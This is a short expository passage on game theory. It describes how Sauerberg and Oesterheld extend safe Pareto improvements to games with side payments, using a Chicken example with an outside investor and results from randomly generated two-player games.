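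Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method by letting the players pay each other or an outsider. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 points in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. The drivers agree to write down their moves instead of driving, and to choose a peaceful outcome whatever they have written. If both have written "dare", they pay an outside investor 24 points, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. They sell the investor the right to this payment in advance and split the price. If each dares one time in six, the right is worth two-thirds of a point on average, and selling it at that price raises the drivers' average total from 5⅓ to 6. The investor must not be able to influence what they write, because he profits when both dare.

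In tests of several methods on randomly generated two-player games, allowing the players to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common. It also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because the players could then argue about how much to pay.
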